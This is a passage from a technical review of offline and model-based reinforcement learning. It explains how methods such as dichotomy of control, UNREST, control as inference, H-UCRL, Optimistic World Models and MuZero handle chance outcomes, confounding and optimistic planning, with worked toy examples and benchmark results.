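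A second version of the theorem covers memoryless policies, provided that rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action. In the example with two choices of 0 or 1, a memoryless policy produces the wrong combinations, but each choice occurs as often as it does in the record, so the average return is the same if each choice earns its own reward.

Consistency ensures that a policy does as well on average as V predicts, but it doesn't guarantee a good policy. A constant z satisfies both constraints, and the policy then imitates the recorded players. In the ticket game, if half of those players bought tickets, the policy would buy one half the time, and V would correctly predict a return of 3.

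### Slippery ice and noisy robots

Yang and colleagues compared their method with return conditioning and with a variational method they call future VAE. They averaged every result over five seeds.

The first test was the two-armed bandit, with 1,000 recorded pulls and p between 0.1 and 0.5. Policies trained by return conditioning or by imitating only the successful pulls favored neither arm at any p. Dichotomy of control came close to the best achievable reward at every p. Future VAE did about as well for small p, but was sensitive to its penalty weight when p was close to 0.5.

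In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of ice to reach a goal. It moves in the intended direction with probability p and otherwise slips to one side. Yang and colleagues recorded 100 episodes for each value of p, using a trained agent that took a random action with probability ε. At ε = 0.3, the Decision Transformer, future VAE and dichotomy of control performed similarly. At ε = 0.5, dichotomy of control did best at every value of p. At ε = 0.7, the other two were barely better than plain imitation, while dichotomy of control still learned reasonable policies. Separating actions from luck therefore helped most when the recorded behaviour was poor, probably because more of its successes were due to luck.

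The last group was mainly simulated robots in MuJoCo: Reacher, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Yang and colleagues added random noise to the actions before the simulator executed them, with a standard deviation that varied during the episode as (1 − e^(−0.01t)) · sin(t) · σ, where t is the step number. They also tested a maze task with occasional noise in the rewards. Both future VAE and dichotomy of control generally beat the Decision Transformer, and dichotomy of control had a clearer advantage on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Future VAE could fail on Reacher when its penalty weight was 1. Future VAE had the advantage of using the best of three weights, whereas dichotomy of control used the same weight everywhere.

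The robot tasks are a mild test of spurious controllability. Their noise is centred on zero, so it makes every action less reliable but creates no large chance rewards like the winning ticket. On Reacher, whose episodes last only 50 steps, the noise also stayed below 40 percent of its full strength.

### What the guarantees leave out

In both methods, training replaces the theorems' strict conditions with penalties, so a leak can survive if it improves the prediction of actions enough. Suppose the encoder in the dinner example can either record dinner or leave it out. Recording it improves the prediction of each buyer's actions by about 0.47 bits and reveals 0.025 bits about the draw. The penalty outweighs the gain only if its weight is above about 19, and Yang and colleagues used a weight of 1. ESPER used weights for the transition term that were 20 to 100 times those for the action term,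 which would be just enough here. But a weight that suppresses every leak may also suppress useful information about actions.

In a large environment, almost every history occurs only once in the record, so the data alone can't show whether z predicts the next state better than the history does. The networks have to generalise from similar situations, and the theorems don't cover the resulting errors.

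Requiring the data to match the world rules out confounding. In the prize-or-frog problem, the record shows a prize after every choice, so no z can improve the prediction and both constraints hold. V(z) is then 1, although the true value is 0. These methods remove only luck that varies within the record.

Neither method combines good parts of different episodes, a skill known as stitching. Suppose a deterministic game has two stages, each worth 10 if the agent plays it well and 0 otherwise. Half the recorded players do well only in the first stage and half only in the second. Every episode returns 10, so no description of an episode has a higher value. Dynamic programming would find the policy that plays both stages well and earns 20. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that dichotomy of control doesn't solve the stitching problem.

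### Cutting the return short

Li and colleagues' uncertainty-aware Decision Transformer, UNREST, identifies moments when chance has a large effect on the return and counts only the rewards before them toward its target. It does this without learning a model of traffic.

To find these moments, they train two networks to predict the distribution of the remaining return. One sees the history up to and including the last action, and the other also sees the new state s_t. The estimated influence of chance is the divergence between the two predictions:

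u_t = D_KL(p(R_t | history, s_t) ‖ p(R_t | history))

If the new state hardly changes the forecast, the last transition involved little relevant chance. In the recorded driving, the change was usually below 0.0001, but it rose sharply when the car approached a traffic light or turned into a road that wasn't yet visible.

Li and colleagues mark every step with u_t above 3 as uncertain. At other steps, the policy's target is the sum of rewards up to the next uncertain stretch and the number of steps that sum covers. Within an uncertain stretch, the policy gets a blank target and imitates the recorded driver. While driving, the agent estimates the uncertainty of its current state from the five most similar recorded states. If the state is not uncertain, the agent aims for the 70th percentile of the predicted distribution of returns over the next ten seconds.

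The accompanying guarantee has the same form as Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound, but uses the length of the shortened target instead of the length of the episode. The bound grows with the square of this length, so shortening the target from 1,000 steps to 100 makes the squared term 100 times smaller.

The table shows Li and colleagues' results in CARLA, and the average of three noisy robot tasks modelled on those of Yang and colleagues.

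| Method | Driving score, training town | Driving score, new town | Noisy robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 55.2 | 47.6 | 83.8 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 55.0 | 50.7 | not tested |
| ESPER | 54.8 | 51.2 | 88.8 |
| Dichotomy of control | 56.9 | 54.4 | 92.8 |
| UNREST | 63.5 | 62.9 | 96.0 |

ESPER and dichotomy of control helped with the noisy robots but barely outperformed the Decision Transformer in the training town. Li and colleagues suggest that the methods' training breaks down on long drives with complicated interactions. This is plausible because both methods must estimate which parts of the traffic were predictable before they can remove the rest. But the comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, and most driving scores varied by 2 to 4 points between seeds.

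A simpler version of UNREST, which cuts the record every 100 steps regardless of uncertainty, scored 59.2 in the training town and 58.5 in the new one. Much of the improvement over the Decision Transformer may therefore come from shorter targets, with detecting uncertain moments adding about 4 points.

Shorter targets have a drawback that these tests may not reveal. Using them assumes that driving divides into separate tasks, so that the agent can ignore what happens much later. Insurance violates this assumption, because the premium comes before the uncertain event and the benefit after it. A target that ends at the uncertain event includes the premium but not the benefit, so a policy that aims for a high return could learn to decline insurance. UNREST can also receive the full return as an extra input, which might help, but the full return again includes luck.

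A policy that imitates the recorded driver in uncertain stretches is only as safe there as that driver. Li and colleagues used CARLA's built-in autopilot as the recorded driver, and it scored 74.0 and 75.3 in the two towns, well above every learned method. A policy trained on recordings of reckless drivers would learn to drive recklessly in the stretches where chance matters most.

### Averaging during the search, or before training

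*Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet et al., 2025) introduces the Latent Macro Action Planner, which compresses short sequences of actions into a limited set of codes. If the encoder had access to the return when assigning a code, it might give the same actions in the same state different codes depending on whether they turned out well or badly. A search for high returns would then favor the code for the lucky outcomes. To prevent this, the method withholds the return from the encoder, though the decoder still learns to predict the return from the code. A tree search then samples several possible continuations of each code and averages over them.

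This removes the most obvious leak, but a sequence of several actions can still reveal how chance events turned out, as continuing at full speed could in the braking-car data. The planner reduces this risk by carrying out only the first action and then planning again. Luo and colleagues report that their method consistently beat the Trajectory Transformer, Conservative Q-Learning and Implicit Q-Learning on noisy MuJoCo tasks.

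Other methods replace the achieved returns with value estimates before training. The Q-learning Decision Transformer takes these estimates from Conservative Q-Learning, which in principle addresses both luck and stitching. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) found that it beat the other methods tested in a simulated mobile network when there was little randomness, but did worse than all of them in a lunar landing task, with or without randomness. Its actual returns followed the requested ones poorly, and the value estimates were often inaccurate.

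Russo's way of turning returns into successes needs no encoder or value estimates, so errors in training them can't cause luck to be counted as skill. But it is slower, and one round reached 4.33 in the ticket game, where perfect clusters would give 5 immediately.

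## Planning as probabilistic inference, and optimism used on purpose

A return-conditioned policy infers its actions from recorded successes. An agent with a world model can do something similar without these records by inferring which actions it would probably have taken if the episode had gone well. This approach, called control as inference, uses Bayes' rule to plan. Its simplest form also infers that chance was favourable, so the agent plans as if it could influence chance. Other methods deliberately make a model optimistic so that the agent explores more.

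### Inferring actions from success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a variable O to every step of an episode. It marks the step as successful with probability

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

A probability can't exceed 1, so this definition requires rewards that are never positive. Other rewards work too as long as they have an upper limit, because only the proportions between these probabilities matter. The exponential is convenient because multiplying the success probabilities of all the steps adds up their rewards. If every action is equally likely beforehand, the probability of an episode τ, given success at every step, is

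p(τ | O) ∝ p(s₁) Π_t p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) · exp(Σ_t r(s_t, a_t))

When nothing is random, the transition probabilities are 1 for every possible episode, so the most probable episode is the one with the highest return, and inference finds the best plan.

Chance complicates this. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the probability of success from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the same quantity after the agent takes action a. Averaging probabilities over next states means averaging inside the logarithm:

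Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E_s′[exp V(s′)]

V(s) = log E_a[exp Q(s, a)]

Here E_a is the average over equally likely actions. Bayes' rule also gives the probability of each next state, assuming that the agent will succeed:

p(s′ | s, a, O) = p(s′ | s, a) · exp V(s′) / E_s″[exp V(s″)]

The inferred dynamics therefore overstate the probability of promising states. Levine warns that one excellent outcome can dominate the average of exp V, even if other outcomes are likely and terrible, so the resulting policy is risk-seeking.

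In the coin game, entering and making either call each have an inferred value of log(½e¹⁰ + ½e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 9.31, although their true value is 0. Given a choice between entering and the sure 5, the inferred policy enters 98.7 percent of the time. Under the inferred dynamics, the coin fails to match the call only about twice in a billion games.

An equivalent formula shows how much control over chance the agent assumes:

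log E_p[exp V] = max_q { E_q[V] − D_KL(q ‖ p) }

The agent may replace the true dynamics p with any dynamics q, but incurs a penalty that grows with the difference between them. The penalty for making the coin match the call is log 2, or 0.69, so entering is worth 9.31 instead of 10. This penalty is far too small to prevent bad gambles. For making the lottery ticket win, it is −log 0.01, or 4.6, so the ticket appears to be worth 95.4. At odds of one in a billion, the ticket would still appear to be worth 79.3.

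Little and Thiebaux considered the same logarithmic penalty for planners that choose their outcomes, but inference sums the probabilities of all routes to success instead of using only the most probable route. The exponential also separates this method from Russo's, where the probability of success is proportional to the return itself.

### Raising the temperature

A common variant divides every reward by a temperature α before taking the exponential. In the original units of reward, the value of a chance event becomes

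α log E[exp(V/α)] ≈ E[V] + Var[V]/(2α)

The approximation holds at high temperatures, where the bonus for variance shrinks and the value approaches the mean. As the temperature α approaches zero, the value approaches the best possible outcome, as in joint maximisation. In the coin game, entering appears to be worth 6.63 at a temperature of 5, 4.34 at 10 and 0.50 at 100. At temperatures above about 8.2, leaving with the sure 5 looks better.

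But a higher temperature also makes the policy more random, because the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/α). At a temperature of 100, the agent values entering almost correctly, but that value hardly affects its choice, so it enters 49 percent of the time. No temperature brings this below about 47 percent, because lower temperatures make the agent overrate the gamble and higher ones make it act almost at random.

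### Letting only the policy change

Levine's repair is to forbid the inference to change the dynamics. Instead of the exact distribution of successful episodes, the agent looks for the closest distribution that it could produce in the real environment:

q(τ) = p(s₁) Π_t p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) π(a_t | s_t)

Only the policy π can vary. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by the best member of a simpler family. Its usual objective is a lower bound on the log probability of success, which follows from Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms):

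log p(O) ≥ E_q[log p(τ, O) − log q(τ)]

Both terms on the right contain the same starting and transition probabilities, which cancel. Apart from a constant, this leaves

E_q[Σ_t (r(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t))]

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are. Maximising the reward plus this entropy is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Solving the problem backwards from the last step gives

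Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E_s′[V(s′)]

The formula for V stays the same, so the agent still takes a soft maximum over its actions, but it now takes an ordinary average over chance, as in the Bellman equation. In the coin game, both calls and entering are then worth 0.

The table shows how often each version enters instead of taking the sure 5.

| Temperature | Inferred dynamics | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
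| 0.1 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 58% | 27% |
| 10 | 48% | 38% |
| 100 | 49% | 49% |

Lowering the temperature now brings the agent closer to the best policy, whereas with the inferred dynamics it makes the gambling worse.

Restricting the family of distributions normally makes a calculation feasible but less accurate. Here the restriction improves the plan, because it builds in the fact that the agent chooses its actions but not how the coin lands. The exact answer leaves this fact out. With a more flexible approximation, the plan would be based on something closer to the exact distribution of successful episodes, and the agent would gamble more.

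The coin game requires both fixing the dynamics and keeping the policy from using hidden information. If the model's state includes how the coin has landed, a policy that depends on the whole state can use that result, and entering is again worth 9.31 at a temperature of 1. Levine notes that the same framework allows a policy that depends on only part of the state.

### When optimism corrects itself

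The agent discussed so far knows the probability of each outcome. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticises Levine's framing and starts instead from the problem of learning to control an unknown system. Such an agent has a reason to be optimistic, because trying an action that might be good is a way to find out whether it is.

Suppose someone glues the coin to the table before the first of 100 games, with heads and tails equally likely. An agent that averages over the two possibilities and considers one game at a time values entering at 0. It therefore takes the sure 5 every time, never learns which side is up, and finishes with 500. An optimistic agent assumes that its first call will be right, so it enters. It wins or loses 10, but either way it learns which side is up and wins the other 99 games, for an average total of 990.

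If someone tosses the coin again before each game, the same optimism lowers the agent's average reward by 5 per game. The agent enters 100 times, its total reward averages 0, and it knows no more about the next toss than it did at the start. Data can therefore correct optimism about something the agent can learn, but not optimism about irreducible randomness.

The correction can require a large loss, though. If a wrong call lost 10,000, the optimistic agent's average total in the glued-coin game would be −4,005. It would learn the truth in one game but never recover the loss. An optimist who doesn't know whether a climb is survivable may die on the first attempt. A planner that averages over its uncertainty and also counts the future benefit of learning would play the original glued-coin game but refuse the one with the larger penalty. Such planning usually takes too much computation to be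 practical, so optimism is a simpler substitute, suitable mainly where mistakes do little harm, as in a simulator.

### Imaginary controls in H-UCRL

Deliberate optimism needs a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, do this in a method called H-UCRL. Their model predicts the next state as

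s′ = μ(s, a) + β Σ(s, a) η(s, a) + ω

Here μ is the model's best guess, Σ is its uncertainty about the true dynamics, β sets how large an error counts as plausible, and ω is random noise. Each component of η lies between −1 and 1 and selects one of the plausible predictions. The planner solves

max_π max_η E_ω[Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)]

It chooses the policy and η together but averages over the noise. In effect, it gets extra controls that it can use without penalty, but they can move the next state only as far as the model's uncertainty allows. For the simulated running robot Half-Cheetah, this adds 17 imaginary controls to the 6 real ones. The agent carries out only the real actions, observes what happens, and updates the model. As Σ shrinks, the imaginary controls have less effect on the predicted next state.

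An older optimistic approach searches over policies and entire plausible models, which is usually intractable. With η as an additional action, existing planning algorithms can solve the problem.

Curi and colleagues prove a bound on the total regret after T episodes, the sum of the shortfalls from the best policy. With N steps per episode, it grows as

(L_σ β)^N · √(T N³ I_T)

L_σ limits how abruptly the model's uncertainty can change between situations. I_T is the largest total of squared uncertainty the model could encounter over the T episodes. The average shortfall per episode goes to zero if I_T grows more slowly than T. Curi and colleagues prove that it does for Gaussian processes, a common class of models. The bound requires the true dynamics to lie within the model's stated range of error. It can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, so it is more informative about whether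 the agent eventually learns than about how long learning takes.

This theorem makes the argument about ignorance precise. If Σ also included irreducible noise, the uncertainty would never fall below a fixed level, I_T would grow in proportion to T, and the bound would no longer guarantee that the agent learns the best policy.

In one of the experiments, optimism helped when large actions were penalized. A pendulum starts out hanging down, and the agent earns a reward only after swinging it up. Without the penalty, all the methods succeeded. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a planner that averaged over its uncertainty succeeded only sometimes, and at 0.2 only H-UCRL succeeded. The averaging planner left the pendulum hanging because the small chance of finding the reward didn't outweigh the penalty.

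Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible model per episode and plans as if it were true, also failed at 0.2, even when Curi and colleagues drew from 100 networks instead of 5. They suggest that each network may be optimistic in some situations and pessimistic in others, whereas H-UCRL can select a favourable prediction at every step. All the methods did equally well on two robot-arm tasks with frequent rewards, but H-UCRL did better on Half-Cheetah and on an arm task with sparse rewards.

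The implementation separates ignorance from randomness less cleanly than the theory does. According to the paper's appendix, Σ for the neural networks comes from the variance of the ensemble's combined prediction, which includes both the disagreement between the networks and the noise that each predicts. Suppose five networks all predict that the next position has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because they agree, the imaginary controls should have no effect. With the combined variance, however, the planner could still shift the position by up to β, no matter how much data it collected. The tasks contain little randomness, so the reported results would hardly reveal this problem.

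Later implementations raise the same issue. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) runs H-UCRL by drawing several next states within the model's range of uncertainty and keeping the one with the highest reward. This resembles the search that made driving planners choose cooperative traffic, except that here the range should reflect only what the model has yet to learn. Whether it does depends on how the designer calculates it.

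The separation also matters for pessimism. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) selects the agent's policy optimistically and an adversary's policy pessimistically. Epistemic uncertainty in the model limits both estimates. This caution should fade as the agent learns, unlike SPLT's worst case over traffic.

### Optimistic dynamics with a corrected reward

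Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, allow the model to be optimistic about randomness itself and change the reward to compensate. For a single decision with a positive return R, their idea follows from Jensen's inequality:

log E_p[R] ≥ E_q[log R + log(p/q)]

The left side is the logarithm of the true average return. On the right, q can be any dynamics the agent imagines. The term log(p/q) lowers the reward for outcomes that are more probable in the model than in the world. The two sides are equal when q is proportional to p · R, so the best imagined dynamics make high-return outcomes more probable than they are in the world.

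The method can't handle a reward of zero, so suppose a losing ticket in the ticket game pays a negligible positive amount. The best imagined dynamics then make the ticket win almost every time. But the corrected reward for winning is log 100 + log(0.01/1) = log 1, which gives the ticket its correct value of 1. The agent compares log 1 with log 5 and takes the sure payment.

Control as inference subtracts the same penalty of 4.6, but from 100 instead of from log 100. An earlier method, variational model-based policy optimisation (VMBPO), also omits the logarithm of the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues show that its objective is an upper bound on the average return and that it rewards variance. In a test with three states, the state on the right gave slightly more reward than the one on the left, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. VMBPO went right and received less reward than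 their own method, which went left.

For longer episodes, their main objective is

E_q[Σ_t γᵗ ((1 − γ) log r_t + log(p_t/q_t) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ))]

Here p_t and q_t are the true and imagined probabilities of the transition at step t. This is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true average return for every policy and every model. Raising the bound doesn't always lead to the best policy, because it favours steady rewards even in a deterministic world. With a discount factor close to 1, it ranks a constant reward of 30 above rewards that alternate between 1 and 99, which average 50. Eysenbach and colleagues derived a tighter version that avoids the gap, but had not found an algorithm for it.

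They tested the main version on a ten-by-ten grid where noise pushed the agent to neighbouring squares with equal probability. In the learned model, the noise pushed it towards the goal. Training with this model and the corrected reward solved the task faster than Q-learning with a perfect model. Optimism about randomness can therefore speed up learning without causing gambling, provided the reward penalises the agent for every favourable change to the odds.

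The agent needs the true transition probabilities to calculate the correction, but it usually doesn't know them. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio p/q with a classifier that learns to distinguish real transitions from imagined ones. If the classifier isn't perfect, the bound may fail. In the grid tests, the correction also protected against ordinary model errors. When the model was too coarse to represent obstacles, the correction steered the agent away from them, while an agent without it tried to walk through a wall.

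But on larger robot tasks, the correction reduced performance because it discouraged the agent from exploring places where the model was inaccurate. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore kept the optimistic model but trained the policy on the original reward, which removes the protection against spurious controllability. In the ticket game, the ticket would win almost every time in the model, so its estimated value would be nearly 100.

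This simplified version matched a standard model-based method on three locomotion tasks and beat it on all four tasks in a set involving robotic manipulation. Its value estimates were also more accurate than the standard method's on a drawer-opening task. These results don't show that dropping the correction is safe when outcomes are random, since the robot tasks that Eysenbach and colleagues examined in detail were deterministic. Even in those tasks, the model falsely predicted helpful events, such as a puck sliding towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it, or the running robot staying upright after tripping.

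### Optimistic World Models

*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) adds optimism to DreamerV3, an agent that compresses its observations into latent variables and trains its policy on episodes generated by its world model. The aim is to address errors that persist because an agent learns only about what it does. Its model may correctly predict the results of its current policy, wrongly predict that everything else is worse, and never receive the data that would correct this.

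Their remedy goes back to work by Kumar and Becker in 1982. They choose the model that maximises

α(t) · max_π J(p, π) + (average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions)

J(p, π) is the return that model p predicts for policy π, and α(t) is the weight on optimism at time t. In small problems, theory guarantees that the agent eventually finds the best policy if α(t) shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/t. Optimism makes the agent explore early on, before the data outweigh it.

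In the DreamerV3 version, the additional loss is

L = −α Σ_t A_t log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − η Σ_t H(p(· | s_t, a_t))

The advantage A_t measures how much better an imagined episode turned out than the agent's value estimate predicted. The first term makes transitions that preceded good results more probable. The second rewards entropy H, which discourages the model from settling on a single outcome too early. Mete and colleagues point out that the loss has the same form as the one that trains the policy, with the next state in place of the action. Training therefore adjusts the environment's imagined responses in the same way as the agent's behaviour, and only the usual requirement to fit the recorded data limits this.

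Mete and colleagues used a constant α of 0.0001. On 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, the mean score rose from 97 to 153 percent of human performance. But Krull and Up N Down account for about 97 percent of this gain. On the other 24 games, the mean rose only from about 70 to 72 percent. The table shows results for these two games and for three tasks with sparse rewards, each over ten seeds.

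| Task | DreamerV3, mean | DreamerV3, median | Optimistic version, mean | Optimistic version, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 8,320 | 8,955 | 16,816 | 7,215 |
| Up N Down | 24,954 | 14,185 | 91,717 | 51,325 |
| Private Eye | 894 | 100 | 1,676 | 100 |
| Acrobot swing-up, sparse | 8.4 | 1.5 | 34.6 | 28.0 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, sparse | 664 | 762 | 747 | 784 |

The typical run on Krull got worse, so a few very high scores must have produced the higher mean. The improvements on Up N Down and Acrobot are more convincing because the medians rose as well. When Mete and colleagues added the same loss to another world-model agent, STORM, the mean Atari score rose from 76 to 81 percent.

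This method biases every transition towards a good result, including those that depend on chance. Unlike H-UCRL, it doesn't estimate how much the model has yet to learn. It separates ignorance from randomness only indirectly, because the data counteract this bias where the agent has plenty of experience.

The ticket game shows how well this works. Suppose the record consists of a great many ticket purchases, and apply the 1982 objective to a policy that always buys. With α = 0.0001, the model puts the chance of winning at 1.01 percent instead of 1 percent, which is harmless. With α = 0.1, it puts the chance at 90 percent, and more purchases wouldn't change this. In their experiments, Mete and colleagues also found that a weight of 0.1 greatly reduced performance, though they did not test whether gambling was the cause. (Their agent scales the advantages by the spread of returns, so the effect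 of a given weight would differ.)

A small constant weight can still make the agent too optimistic if ticket purchases are rare in the record. When they make up one in a thousand episodes, they affect the average log-likelihood so little that α = 0.0001 again raises the apparent chance of winning to 90 percent. The agent then buys tickets until the data outweigh the optimism, and stops until purchases are again rare in the record. In the long run, it would buy tickets in about 0.8 percent of episodes. With the shrinking weight that the theory requires, this share would fall towards zero. Mete and colleagues acknowledge that a constant weight is probably too simple, and suggest adapting it during training.

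## World models that leave out the chance event

The world models at the end of the previous section were deliberately optimistic. A model can also become optimistic by accident, even if it fits its data perfectly, when it leaves out a chance event that the recorded agent could see.

If an agent observes camera images, a full model of its observations has to predict images, which takes a lot of computation and spends much of it on details that don't matter for the decision. Designers can avoid this with a partial model, which predicts only part of what the agent will observe. The simplest kind takes a starting state and a sequence of actions and predicts the reward, without predicting the observations in between. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, show that leaving out the observations is safe when nothing is random but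 can badly mislead a planner otherwise.

### Planning to hug a bear

In their example, an agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It sees which bear it has met, then hugs it or runs away. Hugging the teddy is worth 1, hugging the grizzly −0.5, and running away 0. The agent can also stay at home, which is always worth 0.6. Staying at home is the best choice, because even an agent that always reacts correctly in the forest averages only ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5.

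Suppose the record comes from an agent that hugged every teddy and ran from every grizzly. A partial model predicts the final reward r₂ from the starting state s₀ and the actions a₀ and a₁, leaving out s₁, the encounter with the bear. Every recorded episode with the actions "visit, hug" ended with a reward of 1, so the model predicts 1 for that plan, as if choosing to hug guaranteed that the bear would be a teddy. The planner compares 1 with 0.6 and goes to the forest.

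Written out, the model learns

p(r₂ | s₀, a₀, a₁) = Σ_s₁ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀, a₁) · p(r₂ | s₁, a₁)

where, by Bayes' rule,

p(s₁ | s₀, a₀, a₁) ∝ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁)

Here π is the policy of the recorded agent. That agent looked before it hugged, so a hug in the record is evidence of a teddy. The planner forms its intention to hug before it has seen any bear, so that intention is not evidence of a teddy.

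The predicted value of 1 is the most the agent could get if it chose the bear as well as the plan. Even an agent that knew, before deciding whether to leave home, which bear was waiting would average only 0.8, because it would go out for the teddy and stay in for the grizzly.

The error grows as the recorded agent gets better, which is a problem in reinforcement learning, where the agent that produces the data is supposed to improve. If the recorded agent reacted correctly with probability q to either bear, the model's predicted value for "visit, hug" is q · 1 − (1 − q) · 0.5. With q = 0.5, the recorded agent acted at random and the model predicts 0.25, which is correct for a plan to hug whatever appears. With q = 0.9, it predicts 0.85. The planner prefers the forest once q exceeds about 0.73. Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for the forest and found the same pattern,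 with the model's best predicted value becoming unrealistically high for good policies.

They also mention that a model trained on hospital records could learn that leaving the hospital makes patients healthier, because doctors mostly discharge patients who have recovered.

### Conditioning on an action and intervening on it

The bear is the confounder here, as a causal diagram makes clear with an arrow for each direct influence:

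```
    In the record            Under intervention

         bear                       bear
        /    \                          \
       v      v                          v
   action --> reward         action --> reward
```

Conditioning on a hug selects the episodes in which the agent hugged and asks what reward followed. Intervening means making the agent hug regardless of the bear, which removes the arrow from the bear to the action. The usual notation for an intervention is do(a), and its effect here is

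p(r₂ | s₀, do(a₀), do(a₁)) = Σ_s₁ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(r₂ | s₁, a₁)

The formula is the same as before, except that the probability of each bear no longer depends on a₁. Planning to hug is now worth 0.25 and planning to run is worth 0, so the agent stays at home.

But these values are too low for an agent that will see the bear before it acts. If staying at home were worth 0.4, a planner that valued the forest at 0.25 would choose to stay, although the forest is worth 0.5 to an agent that reacts correctly. A good correction therefore has to let the planner change the agent's rule for reacting to the bear, not just a fixed sequence of actions.

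### How MuZero plans

MuZero is the best-known system with a partial model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi using a learned model of the rules, which AlphaZero had been given. MuZero also set a record for average performance on 57 Atari games.

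The model has three parts. A representation function turns past observations into an internal state. A dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state. A prediction function takes an internal state and estimates its value, which is the expected return from there on, and a prior policy, which gives each action a probability. An internal state only has to support the predictions of reward, value and policy, so it doesn't have to resemble the board or the screen.

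To train its networks, MuZero feeds the actions from a stretch of recorded play into the model for five steps. It adjusts the networks so that the predicted rewards match the recorded ones, the predicted values match the returns that followed, and the prior policy matches the weight the search gave each action at the time.

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible action sequences by running many simulations, 800 per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts at the current state and repeatedly takes the action with the highest

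Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that action, P is its prior probability, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the sum of these counts over all actions in s. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. The second term steers the search towards actions with a high prior probability but few visits. When a simulation reaches an action not yet tried in that state, the dynamics function computes a new internal state, and the search averages the predicted return into Q for every action along the path. The agent then favours the action with the most visits.

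MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so each action leads to exactly one internal state. This causes no problem in chess, because the moves of both players determine the position and the search includes both. In the forest, however, one internal state has to represent both bears. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to future work, and Stochastic MuZero later addressed them.

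### Where MuZero's values go wrong

Rezende and colleagues analyse the consequences in an appendix. Let V̂(s₀, a₀) be the learned value after the first action and V̂(s₀, a₀, a₁) the learned value after the second. V̂(s₀, a₀) is correct for the recorded policy because the model receives s₀, so nothing hidden influenced both a₀ and the return. In the bear example, this value is 0.5 after "visit". V̂(s₀, a₀, a₁) can be biased because s₁ is a confounder. In the example, it is 1 after "visit, hug" and 0 after "visit, run".

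These numbers cause no trouble as long as the planner weights them as often as they occurred in the record. The recorded agent hugged half the time, and ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 gives the correct 0.5. But a planner looks for a better policy ψ than the recorded one, and evaluates it as

Σ_a₁ ψ(a₁ | s₀, a₀) · V̂(s₀, a₀, a₁)

If ψ always hugs, this gives 1. The model is accurate for the behaviour that produced its data but becomes wrong when the search changes that behaviour.

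The corrected sum includes an intermediate variable z₁, through which the bear influenced the recorded action:

Σ_z₁ p(z₁ | s₀, a₀) Σ_a₁ ψ(a₁ | s₀, a₀, z₁) · V̂(s₀, a₀, z₁, a₁)

The planner averages over z₁ and chooses an action separately for each value of z₁. If z₁ reveals which bear the agent met, the best reaction gives a sum of 0.5, so the planner stays at home.

In their experiments, MuZero-style search did surprisingly well in random environments even with the uncorrected model. Rezende and colleagues examined search trees for the bear problem and found several features that reduce the error. The search reaches the correct value V̂(s₀, a₀) before any of the biased ones, and because this value is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the alternative, the search is less likely to explore the forest further. The prior policy also makes this less likely, unless visiting the forest is already the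 most probable action. And because Q averages the values of all simulations, the correct value loses its influence only gradually, though this protection can be weak. If the first simulation returns 0.5 and the following ones all return 1, the average is 0.75 after two simulations and 0.95 after ten. Adding chance nodes to the search also helped the uncorrected model, but only because the tree became wider and shallower, so the search relied more on the correct early value.

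The prior policy also keeps the search near familiar action sequences, where the model is more accurate. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) studied deterministic versions of two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, and found that MuZero's model predicted returns less accurately for action sequences that the agent rarely took. When they gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the value network with random simulated play, search with the learned model failed completely on two of the three tasks. These were ordinary model errors, since the tasks contained no chance, but the same restraint should help in the forest, where the model is correct for the recorded behaviour. The restraint also limits how far planning can improve on that behaviour. On Breakout, search with the learned model, guided by the prior, was no better than following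 the prior policy without search.

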